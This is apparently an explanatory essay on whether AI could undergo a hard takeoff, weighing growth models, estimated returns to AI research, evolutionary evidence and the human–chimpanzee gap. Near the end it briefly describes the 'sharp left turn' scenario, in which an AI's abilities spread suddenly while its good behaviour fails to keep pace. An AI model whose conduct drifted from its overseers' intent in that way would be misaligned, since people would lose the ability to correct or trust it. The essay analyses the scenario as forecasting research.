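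Thorstad makes a similar demand of the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that a modest gain in ability can lead to a large gain in what a person designs, and gave Alan Turing as an example. Turing's abilities may have been only somewhat greater than an average person's, but he helped to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. High returns at one point are no evidence that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement.

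### Estimates of the returns

Recent models build in the growing difficulty of ideas and ask whether a growing AI workforce could outpace it. The usual starting point is an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology (here, the efficiency of AI software), L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is less than 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth slows if L stays fixed.

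Now suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run, so L rises in proportion to A. As Ord shows, substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

This has the same form as dy/dt = k·y^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes if λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is above 1. The β term represents Thorstad's harder ideas, so growth still accelerates as ideas get harder, as long as β is smaller than λ.

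Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, report an estimate of 1.2 doublings for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate is just above the threshold, but the range extends far to both sides of it. They also describe two slower feedback loops. In one, AI designs better chips. In the other, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them.

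| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce a stock of new chips | 65% | A further million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | A further 100,000-fold on Earth |

Together, the first two loops have about a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three have about 90%. These estimates are judgements based on sparse data, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They are also a problem for hard takeoff in particular, because the loop most likely to accelerate is the slowest. Building chip factories takes years, so a takeoff within months depends mainly on the software loop, which Davidson and colleagues give even odds of accelerating.

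Their conversion from computing power to capability resembles Wallace's rule. They say that in recent years, each thousandfold increase in effective computing power has produced a jump in capability about as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. The whole software gain would therefore produce about four such jumps. Wallace and Thorstad could accept this ratio, and the takeoff could still be fast, because in an accelerating loop each thousandfold increase takes less time than the last.

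Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 doublings from the history of three subfields of AI. If returns stayed at those levels after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and what takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

They acknowledge many other possible obstacles, including the limits on experiments and training time mentioned earlier. It is unclear whether small experiments can replace large ones. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. They know of no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

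Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a way to include partial automation using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make an AI 0.5% more capable, and that a 1% more capable AI speeds up the improvement of algorithms by 0.8%. The strength of this loop is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Existing algorithms also directly help or hinder the search for new ones, which might add another 0.3. The total is then 0.7, so progress fizzles unless people keep adding labour or computing power, whereas a total above 1 would make progress accelerate without outside help.

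The total can also change along the way. Suppose that training an AI has two stages that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. Progress may be very fast at first, but even cutting that stage's cost to zero would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others. Amdahl's law applies here too, and it is much harder to dismiss than in Wallace's version because the job has definite parts.

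They roughly calculate that the loop is below the threshold in 2026. A one-unit gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to sustain an acceleration. They estimate that it raises productivity by about 9%, though that figure has been rising. This doesn't contradict the estimates above 1 from Chan and colleagues, which apply only after full automation.

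In most of these models, A stands for efficiency, so the explosion is in the number of AI researchers that a given stock of computers can run, not in how intelligent each one is. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might improve quickly at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, and much more slowly at work that is hard to check. An AI like that would satisfy the equations without being vastly superhuman in general.

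### How long each round takes

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but in practice an AI has to finish a better version before that version can start work on the next. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time.

He proves that growth cannot reach a vertical asymptote unless this time approaches zero. If every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a day, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite, however large the gains have become.

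To reach infinity by some date, the process must complete infinitely many rounds before then. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The process can meet it if the rounds shrink fast enough. For example, rounds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, all fit within one year. It isn't enough for the length of the rounds to approach zero, because rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, eventually add up to more than any finite total.

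Capability must also grow without limit as the rounds go on, but the gains need not get larger, since one unit per round would be enough. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and capability passes every finite level before then. If either condition fails, there is no asymptote.

A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. If computers do the research that doubles their own speed, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and they reach infinite speed after four years. No real factory could keep up with this schedule. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero and expects them to reach a floor. Growth would accelerate while the rounds of improvement were getting shorter. It might then settle into fast exponential growth at machine speed, and level off as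 the AI approached some limit on its abilities.

The time each round of improvement takes gives critics a more specific objection than diminishing returns in general. Models like Bostrom's, in which intelligence becomes infinite on a certain date, require rounds that take almost no time. Anyone who relies on these models has to explain how a training run could become that short.

This weakens the case for a hard takeoff less than it might seem, because a hard takeoff doesn't require capability to reach infinity. Suppose that an AI's capability starts at 1 and that each month it gains the square of its current level. The continuous equation, dy/dt = y², reaches infinity after one month. The monthly version is still finite after five months, but it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which is still an abrupt rise. Ord also notes that self-improvement could be dangerous without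 changing the shape of the curve. If it only made everything ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Ord's analysis weakens both sides' arguments from measurements. Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the returns and the generation times, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an asymptote. If an AI's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% and then to 30%, its growth would be faster than exponential, and it would refute Wallace if it continued. But a growth rate that keeps rising by ten percentage points a month never produces an asymptote. Ord still counts high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion and low ones as some evidence against it.

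For a takeoff within months, the minimum length of each round of improvement may matter more than the returns. A thousandfold gain in six months requires an improvement of only 4% per round if a round lasts a day, and about 30% if it lasts a week. If a round lasts three months, roughly the time Davidson and colleagues give for training a leading model, there is time for only two, and each would have to multiply capability by about 32. Developers can shorten the rounds by improving a model after its main training, which is much faster, but Ord expects the quickest loops to stop producing gains soon if the rest of the system stays the same.

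## What evolution's many parallel trials show

In natural selection, each round of improvement takes a generation and involves an enormous number of organisms. In the evolutionary record argument, critics reason that a search this large would have found some sudden gains in intelligence if they were easy to find.

### The size of the search

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) ask whether the evolution of humans shows that engineers can build human-level AI, and they collect estimates of how large evolution's search was. They cite one very rough estimate that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have ever lived. If that includes microbes, the low end must be too small, because about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today. But microbes have no nervous systems, and nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so most of those creatures were never candidates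 for a gain in intelligence.

Insects give a more relevant count. About 10^19 of them are alive now. If there have been as many for 400 million years, with one generation a year, about 4 × 10^27 insects have lived. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee just under a million. Shulman and Bostrom assume that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, then multiply the total by ten to include all other animals. This gives 10^25 neurons at any one time. Before farming there were fewer than ten million humans, and they had less than a ten-millionth of that number of neurons.

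Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, with a very simple model of each neuron, would take about 10^37 calculations a second. The most powerful supercomputer in 2012 managed about 10^16. Shulman and Bostrom think that good design could avoid much of this computation, but they cannot tell whether it would reduce the total by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25. With that much uncertainty, we can infer little from the number of trials about how hard any particular gain was to find.

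Very few of these lives were trials of a large gain in intelligence. A young animal is nearly a copy of its parents, so no fly has offspring as intelligent as a crow. Gains beyond the most intelligent animals have to build on brains that are already large, and animals with large brains are comparatively few and breed slowly.

### How far other animals got

Brains grew very slowly by the standards of a takeoff. Suppose our ancestors had a few thousand neurons 560 million years ago, like many small insects today. Humans have just under 10^11. That increase is about 25 doublings, or one every 22 million years on average, and most animal lineages gained far less. Neuron counts are only a rough guide to intelligence, but this growth was nothing like a thousandfold gain within months.

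Several lineages nevertheless evolved impressive intelligence independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and also gave rise to earthworms. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. They remember, signal to each other by sight and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and deceive other crows to protect their food stores. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to the non-human great apes in tool use and sense of number. Dolphins also have advanced abilities, though they may lack a body part suited to handling tools.

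The critics' best evidence is that intelligence rose from several separate starting points and was evidently useful each time, yet none of these animals went on to anything like human-level intelligence. Octopuses and their ancestors had more than half a billion years to do so. Behaviour leaves few fossils, so it is hard to tell whether intelligence in such lineages has levelled off or is still rising very slowly. Neither would be a sudden gain, so the difference hardly matters to the critics' argument.

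But the same evidence counts against the succession objection. If octopuses, crows and elephants all developed complex learning and tool use independently, then evolving these abilities from a primitive nervous system did not take a miracle. Shulman and Bostrom make this argument from convergent evolution, the separate appearance of similar traits in different lineages. Any very improbable steps must have come before the first nervous systems or must lie above the level these animals reached. Hard takeoff concerns the range above human ability, for which no animal provides direct evidence.

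Convergence can also mislead. A crow's brain may work in a way that cannot be extended much further, just as a chess program can beat any human player without being a step towards general intelligence. The clever lineages may also have been lucky enough to inherit the same obscure trait, which made their later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved many times with very different structures, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had.

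### Why selection could pass over a large gain

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, and greater intelligence often doesn't. A larger brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Selection also acts on every other trait, and much of it is driven by the continuing contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that are always fatal keep arising, because past failures don't make them less likely to recur. An engineer breeding programs for intelligence could avoid most of this waste.

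A very large gain in intelligence would plausibly outweigh its drawbacks if it arrived all at once, but if it came in small steps, each step would also have to help the animal reproduce. Crows may have stopped getting smarter because a slightly cleverer crow raises no more chicks, even if evolution could easily produce one. An AI developer, by contrast, selects for capability directly. The evolutionary record argument's first assumption, that selection would probably have kept any large gain, is therefore weaker than it looks.

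Yudkowsky pointed out in *Hard Takeoff* that natural selection also lacks the feedback of recursive self-improvement, because a brain cannot rewrite its own genes. In the growth equation dy/dt = k·y^r, natural selection corresponds roughly to r = 0, since the level already reached (y) hardly changes the speed of improvement. A long record of slow growth under those conditions is some evidence about k for natural selection, but very poor evidence about r for an AI.

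Separate lineages also cannot share their improvements. A useful mutation in an octopus does nothing for crows, whereas one copy of an AI could pass an improvement to all the others. Animal lineages therefore run trials in parallel in a much weaker sense than a research programme does.

Kruel accepts several of these differences in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. He says intelligence can think ahead, experiment directly, borrow solutions and jump across gaps where the intermediate designs would be useless. But he thinks both intelligence and evolution rely on luck for genuine novelty, and that a dramatic improvement in intelligence would require such novelty. If so, a designer's advantage might be modest.

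His example is flight, where no aircraft matches a bird or insect for efficiency and manoeuvrability. But aircraft are far faster and carry far heavier loads, so the comparison depends on what he chooses to measure. His point about luck is harder to dismiss, but a searcher that can retry quickly gets lucky sooner, and an AI might retry far faster than a breeding population.

### Two mutations that help only together

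Biologists can calculate how much the inability to jump gaps slows evolution. Suppose a population has N members, each with a single copy of its genes. Mutation A has no effect by itself. Mutation B is valuable, but only in an organism that also carries A. Let u1 be the chance of A at each birth and u2 the chance of B in a carrier of A. If N is a million and u1 and u2 are both 10^-8, the two mutations would occur together at a single birth about once in ten billion generations.

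Evolution does much better than that, because A can persist for many generations. A new A mutation appears about every hundred generations and starts a family of carriers, whose size drifts at random. Most families die out quickly. The chance that one ever reaches k carriers is 1/k, but one that does lasts roughly another k generations, which allows about k² births. For B to have a fair chance of appearing, k² must be around 1/u2, so k must be around 10,000. Only one family in 10,000 gets that large, and a new one starts about every hundred generations, so the wait is about a million generations.

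In general, the rate per generation is

N × u1 × √u2

Durrett and Schmidt (2008) apply this result in *Waiting for two mutations*. Other researchers had derived it while studying how cancers begin. The result holds when N is much larger than 1/√u2 and much smaller than 1/u1. Here those limits are 10,000 and 100 million, so a population of a million is well within them. In a population much smaller than 10,000, A normally has to spread to every member by chance before B appears, and the wait rises to about 1/u1, or 100 million generations.

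A million generations is only the time until the first organism with both mutations appears, and that organism may well die without offspring. If a new double mutant has a 1% chance of spreading to the whole population, the wait for one that succeeds is ten times longer. If each mutation instead gave a 1% advantage by itself, both would spread through the population in roughly 25,000 generations. The pair takes about 400 times longer only because A is useless alone.

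If A is slightly harmful, the wait grows again. Durrett and Schmidt's formula for this case implies that a disadvantage of 0.1% raises it from a million generations to about ten million, and a disadvantage of 1% to about a hundred million. If a third mutation is needed before anything improves, the same reasoning gives a wait of around 70 million generations, even if both intermediates are harmless.

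Durrett and Schmidt estimated the waiting time for a real type of paired change, in which one mutation disables a switch that controls a gene and another creates a new switch nearby. In fruit flies, which have large populations and about ten generations a year, the change takes a few million years at most, even if the new switch brings no benefit. In humans, with an effective population of about 10,000 and 25 years to a generation, the pair would take about 162 million years just to appear. This figure comes from a simulation because the population is too small for their formula. Large animals with big brains generally resemble humans more than flies in population size and generation time, so they are especially slow to evolve improvements that require paired mutations.

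These waiting times are for one particular pair of mutations, chosen in advance. If a thousand different pairs would do equally well, the wait is about a thousand times shorter. Durrett and Schmidt give this caution about their human figure, because a new switch could arise at many places in a long stretch of DNA. They also criticise Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design, who had argued that such pairs are practically impossible for evolution to produce. His calculations ignored that a population can carry A until B appears, which shortens the wait enormously. The example therefore shows that evolution is biased towards changes that help immediately, but not that it can never produce the others.

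The bias gets worse when an immediate improvement is available. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) models a population that can either gain a mutation that helps immediately or reach something better through a harmful intermediate. With the numbers above, a single mutation with a 1% advantage would spread in about 13,000 generations, long before the better pair of mutations was likely to appear. If the two designs are incompatible, the population may then be stuck with the worse one.

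Sexual reproduction can bring useful mutations together, but it can also split them up. *FFPopSim* (2012), which describes a program for simulating evolution, includes an example where four mutations help only as a complete set. When mutations are rare and the rate at which parents' genes are reshuffled exceeds the set's benefit, the population almost never acquires the set. Most animals with large brains reproduce sexually, so the simple formula may make sets of mutations that lie far apart in their genes look easier to acquire than they are.

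An AI changing its own code could test A and B together, so it wouldn't matter if A were useless alone. But it would still have to think of the right pair. 10,000 possible changes form about 50 million pairs, and trying them all might be slower than improving the program one change at a time. The AI has a large advantage over evolution only if it understands its own design well enough to guess which changes belong together.

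### What a lucky planet's record looks like

Only planets where intelligent life evolved have anyone to study their evolutionary record. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used this to argue that intelligent life is rare. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) set out his reasoning and then criticise it in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year lifespan. He knew of no reason why the time evolution needs to produce intelligence should match the lifetime of a star. If evolution normally needed far less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it normally needed far more, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would mostly do so fairly late. Carter preferred the second explanation and proposed that our evolution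 included one or two hard steps, each so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the time available. His candidates were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development.

The mathematics has a surprising consequence. Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order within a time T, and that their average waiting times, m1 to mn, are all much longer than T. In any short interval dt, the chance of the next step is about dt divided by its average waiting time. The chance that the steps happen at any particular set of times is then about

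dt^n / (m1 × m2 × … × mn)

The probability is the same for every set of times in the right order. Making a step a thousand times harder makes success a thousand times rarer, but it does not change when the steps occur on the planets that succeed. On those planets, the steps fall like n random points on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, including the one after the last step, and each gap averages T/(n + 1).

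Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by Hanson in which someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and nearly everyone fails. In one of Hanson's successful runs, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, so the times don't show that one lock was a hundred times harder than another. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take a similar time in a successful run.

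Earth's history fits this pattern fairly well. Later climate models lowered the estimate of Earth's habitable period to about 5.6 billion years, of which roughly one billion remain. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for hard steps as the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. With five hard steps, the expected gap is 0.93 billion years, and the actual gaps average 0.84 billion.

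The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because T/(n + 1) is only the average gap, and random points tend to bunch. The shortest gap between Earth's five steps is at least half a billion years, but if the model is right, all four gaps would be that long only about 11% of the time. Earth's record is, if anything, more regular than hard steps would usually produce. Some researchers have proposed even spacing as a test for hard steps, so the regularity may partly reflect how people chose the candidate steps.

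An "orderly succession of miracles" is therefore roughly what observers would find in their own past if evolution needed several miracles, so its steady pace cannot show how difficult the steps were. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) states that "the observed timing is then a selection effect, not a rate measurement". This weakens the critics' inference from slow progress to a general limit on progress, and equally weakens the optimistic inference that engineers can build human-level AI because evolution produced us.

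The model does limit how many miracles there can have been. The chance of finishing n hard steps by a given date is proportional to the nth power of the time elapsed. With seven steps, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did, and with a hundred, fewer than one in a billion would have. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were only a few hard steps, and with high confidence at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This doesn't support critics who expect a long chain of miracles on the way to intelligence. But the limit doesn't cover luck that leaves the timing unchanged. For example, planets like ours could be very rare if most planets quickly evolve a type of nervous system that can never support high intelligence.

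### How far observer selection reaches

Observer selection guarantees only that our own ancestors evolved intelligence, so other lineages are better evidence of how easily it evolves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore treats the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants as unbiased evidence. That is right for the abilities these animals have, but observer selection affects the absence of an earlier runaway species. If some dinosaur had developed technology and taken over the planet, humans would probably never have appeared. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that the lack of an equally intelligent species today doesn't prove that such species are hard to evolve, because people have driven many species extinct and already occupy the niche of dominant tool-user.

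Critics can reply with Carter's own point about timing. If runaway gains were easy, the first species to achieve them would usually appear soon after brains evolved, and observers would tend to find themselves early in their planet's history. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) finds that our arrival near the end of Earth's habitable period is evidence, though weak, that life seldom develops intelligence.

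The strength of such evidence also depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some chosen group, such as all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, their own existence also favours hypotheses with more observers like them. Suppose a fair coin determines whether ten people exist or a thousand, in rooms numbered from 1, and one of them finds herself in room 7. Self-sampling gives odds of 100 to 1 that there are only ten people. With self-indication added, the odds are even, because her existence had already made the thousand-person outcome a hundred times more likely before she saw her room number.

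Self-sampling and self-indication can lead to enormously different conclusions about how easily intelligence evolves. Suppose one hypothesis says that nearly every planet with life produces intelligence, and another says that only one in 10^1000 does. Under self-sampling, our existence is not evidence for either, since observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved. Under self-indication, our existence multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by about 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation. They look for evidence that also holds up under self-sampling, and find it mainly in convergent evolution and the timing of hard steps.

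*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises an argument by Whitmire that rejects Carter's starting point about the origin of life. Carter treats life on Earth as certain given that we exist, so it cannot be evidence for either an easy or a hard origin. Whitmire replies that we should judge evidence we already have by how likely it was beforehand, and life on Earth was more likely if life starts easily. The same reasoning applied to intelligence would favour easy evolution, as self-indication does. None of these positions makes the slow record good evidence of a general barrier.

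### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills and colleagues offer an explanation of the record that needs no hard steps. An innovation that seems to have happened only once need not have been improbable, because evidence of other occurrences may be gone. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired light-harvesting bodies directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago, and only three such species are known. If those species had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would recognise the second origin.

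The first lineage to make an innovation can also prevent others from repeating it, by filling the niche or by changing the environment. Early life may have done both. Photosynthesis eventually released the oxygen that destroyed the conditions in which life began.

The same researchers attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow rise of atmospheric oxygen. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had passed. Lighting a fire in the open takes about 88%. On this account, humans could have appeared late without any evolutionary step being improbable. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. They allow that the rise of oxygen may itself have been unlikely, and they suggest looking for similar atmospheres on planets around other stars.

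If they are right, a lack of oxygen accounts for much of the delay before large animals appeared. That helps the defenders of hard takeoff, because a lack of oxygen would not slow down a computer program. But oxygen explains little about the last 400 million years, when crows, elephants and dolphins evolved without a takeoff in intelligence. Their view also helps the critics, because if intelligence did not depend on extraordinary luck, observer selection distorts the record less, and the slow growth of brains is better evidence of how quickly natural selection normally improves them.

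Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) discuss this alternative in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, but still think that some transitions are intrinsically hard, in particular the origins of the genetic code and symbolic language. A genetic code is useless without the cell machinery that reads it, and that machinery is built from instructions in the code. The two have to develop together and keep each other stable, much as mutations A and B are valuable only as a pair. Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to argue that evolution may have only a narrow path through such a transition, where small deviations push it off course.

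They offer this as a conjecture about why a step might be hard and don't estimate how long the step should take, so it doesn't rule out Mills and colleagues' alternative. Even if the conjecture is right, the difficulty comes largely from having to assemble a code and its reader without a designer, whereas programmers routinely write a new computer language and its interpreter together.

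## Why humans pulled ahead of other apes

Our own gain in intelligence is the one that looks sudden in the evolutionary record. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, and since then brains in our line have roughly tripled in size, which is less than two doublings. There are now about eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees' survival depends largely on human decisions.

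The gain was slow by any standard except evolution's. Our ancestors were making stone tools by 2.5 million years ago and making fires by perhaps 1.5 million years ago. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and lived by hunting and gathering for most of the time since. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and writing about 6,000 years after that. Most of the growth in human power therefore came long after the brain had reached its present size, and even the fast part took thousands of years. Defenders of hard takeoff cite humans because so much power followed from a modest change to the brain. The implications for AI depend on why that change led to so much power.

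### A threshold in general intelligence

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky wrote that the DNA humans and chimpanzees share, about 95%, lightly suggested a critical threshold in general intelligence, where a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. The human advantage could instead be the sum of many complex adaptations, since there were millions of years for them to evolve. But human and chimpanzee brains have similar anatomy, and human artefacts became much more sophisticated quite suddenly, a few tens of thousands of years ago.

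He also saw a difficulty with the idea of a final missing part. Evolution can't leave one gear out of a machine and add it last, as an engineer can, because every ancestor had to be a working animal. One candidate for the last changes is the brain's ability to model and control itself. Another is motivation, since our ancestors may have become more curious and started using brainpower they already had.

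These two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the threshold lies in the design of minds, an AI might also cross it abruptly. If our ancestors mainly became curious, engineers could give an AI that motivation from the start, and it would be useful at an earlier stage than our history suggests, with no later jump.

### One missing ability

Humans were an exception to Wallace's general rule in *The Curve of Capability*, under which a threefold increase in brain size should have produced only a step or two of improvement. Wallace argued that this was because chimpanzees had uneven abilities. They outdid anything engineers could build in 2010 at perception, movement and social reasoning, yet a chimpanzee trained in sign language could not parse a sentence as well as a 1980s text adventure game. Our ancestors gained the one ability they lacked, the use of symbols, and the rest of the brain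 was already good enough to exploit it.

He gave two reasons why AI would not repeat this. First, computers had never lagged at handling symbols, and people had worked on every even slightly promising approach, so no key ability would stay missing while the others accumulated. Second, engineers can copy one another's techniques and separate species cannot, which makes it hard for one group to pull far ahead.

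Yudkowsky replied in the comments that chimpanzees were complete packages designed for their environment, not lopsided. He said natural selection had added a little complexity and about four times the computing power, which produced a huge jump in capability. He thought "symbolic processing" was probably the wrong description of what had changed, and suggested that other improvements of this kind were possible, such as an AI's ability to modify its own code.

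This reply identifies a real weakness in Wallace's case. An animal looks lopsided only to someone who knows what it could become, and before humans existed nobody would have listed symbols as what chimpanzees lacked. Wallace therefore cannot be confident that AI has no such gap. Another commenter thought the gap was obvious, since computers in 2010 were extremely lopsided, with superb calculation and no general intelligence. Wallace's point about copying is stronger, but it shows only that one group is unlikely to get far ahead of the others, and all the groups could still take off together.

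### What natural selection rewarded

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a different explanation in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Natural selection did not favour apes that were better at making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so evolution could go millions of years without making simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities. When circumstances changed and selection began to favour them, they could improve very quickly. Christiano thinks evolution gradually improves the traits it selects for, while other traits can improve suddenly. Because AI developers constantly select for usefulness, he expects AI to become more useful fairly smoothly.

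"Smoothly" is relative here, since Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examines the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He focuses on culture because nearly all intellectual work builds on what other people have learned. He divides Christiano's case into two claims. He gives a 50% chance to the first, that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance to the second, that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

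On the first question, Ngo considers three reasons why other apes lack advanced culture:

- It may not be very useful to an animal without human-level memory, reasoning and social skills (40% likely to be the main reason).
- It may be useful, but selection doesn't favour it directly (45%).
- It may be too complex for such an animal to acquire (15%).

Only the second reason fits Christiano's account well. Language needs a speaker and a listener, and the listener needs a reason to trust what they hear, so an individual with slightly better language might gain nothing. But Ngo points out that altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, often starting among relatives. The other two reasons allow for sudden gains in AI, since an ability that was useless or unreachable might become valuable as soon as the supporting skills were good enough.

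Ngo has doubts about the second question because AI researchers also overlook things. The field neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons*. He suspects that no one would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees without having seen an example. If ideas and computing power multiply each other's effects, an overlooked idea that would have brought a small gain on one decade's computers could bring an enormous one on the next decade's. Researchers also don't select for usefulness directly. They train systems on whatever they can measure and hope that the skills carry over, so they could make the same kind of mistake as evolution.

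One reader noticed that Christiano's argument depends on a yes to both questions, which has a probability of only 15% on Ngo's figures, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that each level of detail adds doubt about whether the argument is still about the right thing. He also said that the two questions are closely related, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent is risky.

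A more basic criticism is that evolution did not overlook culture, because it was never selecting for it. If a student learns physics for years and then picks up abstract algebra very quickly, it would be odd to call the delay an oversight, since she was trying to learn physics. Similarly, a monkey with a little more culture may have had no more offspring than its neighbours. Ngo proposed a test in which monkeys are bred for progress towards a technological civilisation, to see whether they improve more steadily than our ancestors did. He leaned slightly towards no, and his critic towards yes. Their disagreement is mostly about the result of this experiment, which nobody can run.

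### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, Yudkowsky accepts that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build power stations, but he thinks this makes the human case more impressive. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans produced a brain that could also master nuclear physics. He concludes that somewhere among possible designs, a small change opens up many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain's technology but less than 10% of our impact.

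Yudkowsky then accuses Christiano of relying on a miracle himself, saying of Christiano's essay, "It's asking for a specific miracle." He argues that for the economy to double over four years before anything more drastic happens, some AI must be general enough to transform the economy and must get past every regulator, yet not be general enough to build a much better AI. Developers must also fail to find anything more general in that time. Yudkowsky sees no reason to treat this sequence as the default.

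This is a fair criticism of the four-year test, which depends on regulation and the pace of adoption as well as on AI, but it works less well against Christiano's main claim. In the same exchange, Christiano asks how quickly AI will be improving when it contributes as much to AI research as people do. If progress has been steady, AI should overtake people when it is about as fast as they are, rather than when it is already doubling its ability every ten seconds. He imagines AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can measure progress well enough to give "about as fast" a meaning.

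Christiano expects the first AIs with general intelligence to be weaker than humans in other respects, because engineers will add generality as early as they can. Yudkowsky concedes that this is very plausible, but adds that such an AI might then be given a hundred times more computing power, whereas no ape could enlarge its brain a hundredfold. So they disagree mainly about what happens after generality arrives, and the history of apes isn't evidence about that.

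### Learning that died with the learner

Quintin Pope thinks the human leap had a specific cause that AI developers will not repeat. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread across many fields while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Much of the case for this "sharp left turn" relies on the analogy with humans.

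When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. It passes on only its genes, which change very slowly. Humans found a way to pass on some of what they had learned through culture, which let them draw on an enormous overhang of lifetime learning. Pope estimates the size of this effect under the heading *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning enters the shared culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

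AI developers don't discard their learning like this. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of splitting it among millions of much smaller ones. They usually start each new model from scratch, but they lose little by doing so because a leading model uses much more computing power than the last. If each model uses four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used a third as much as the newest. Reusing all of that work would be a gain of one third, compared with Pope's hundred-thousandfold gain for humans.

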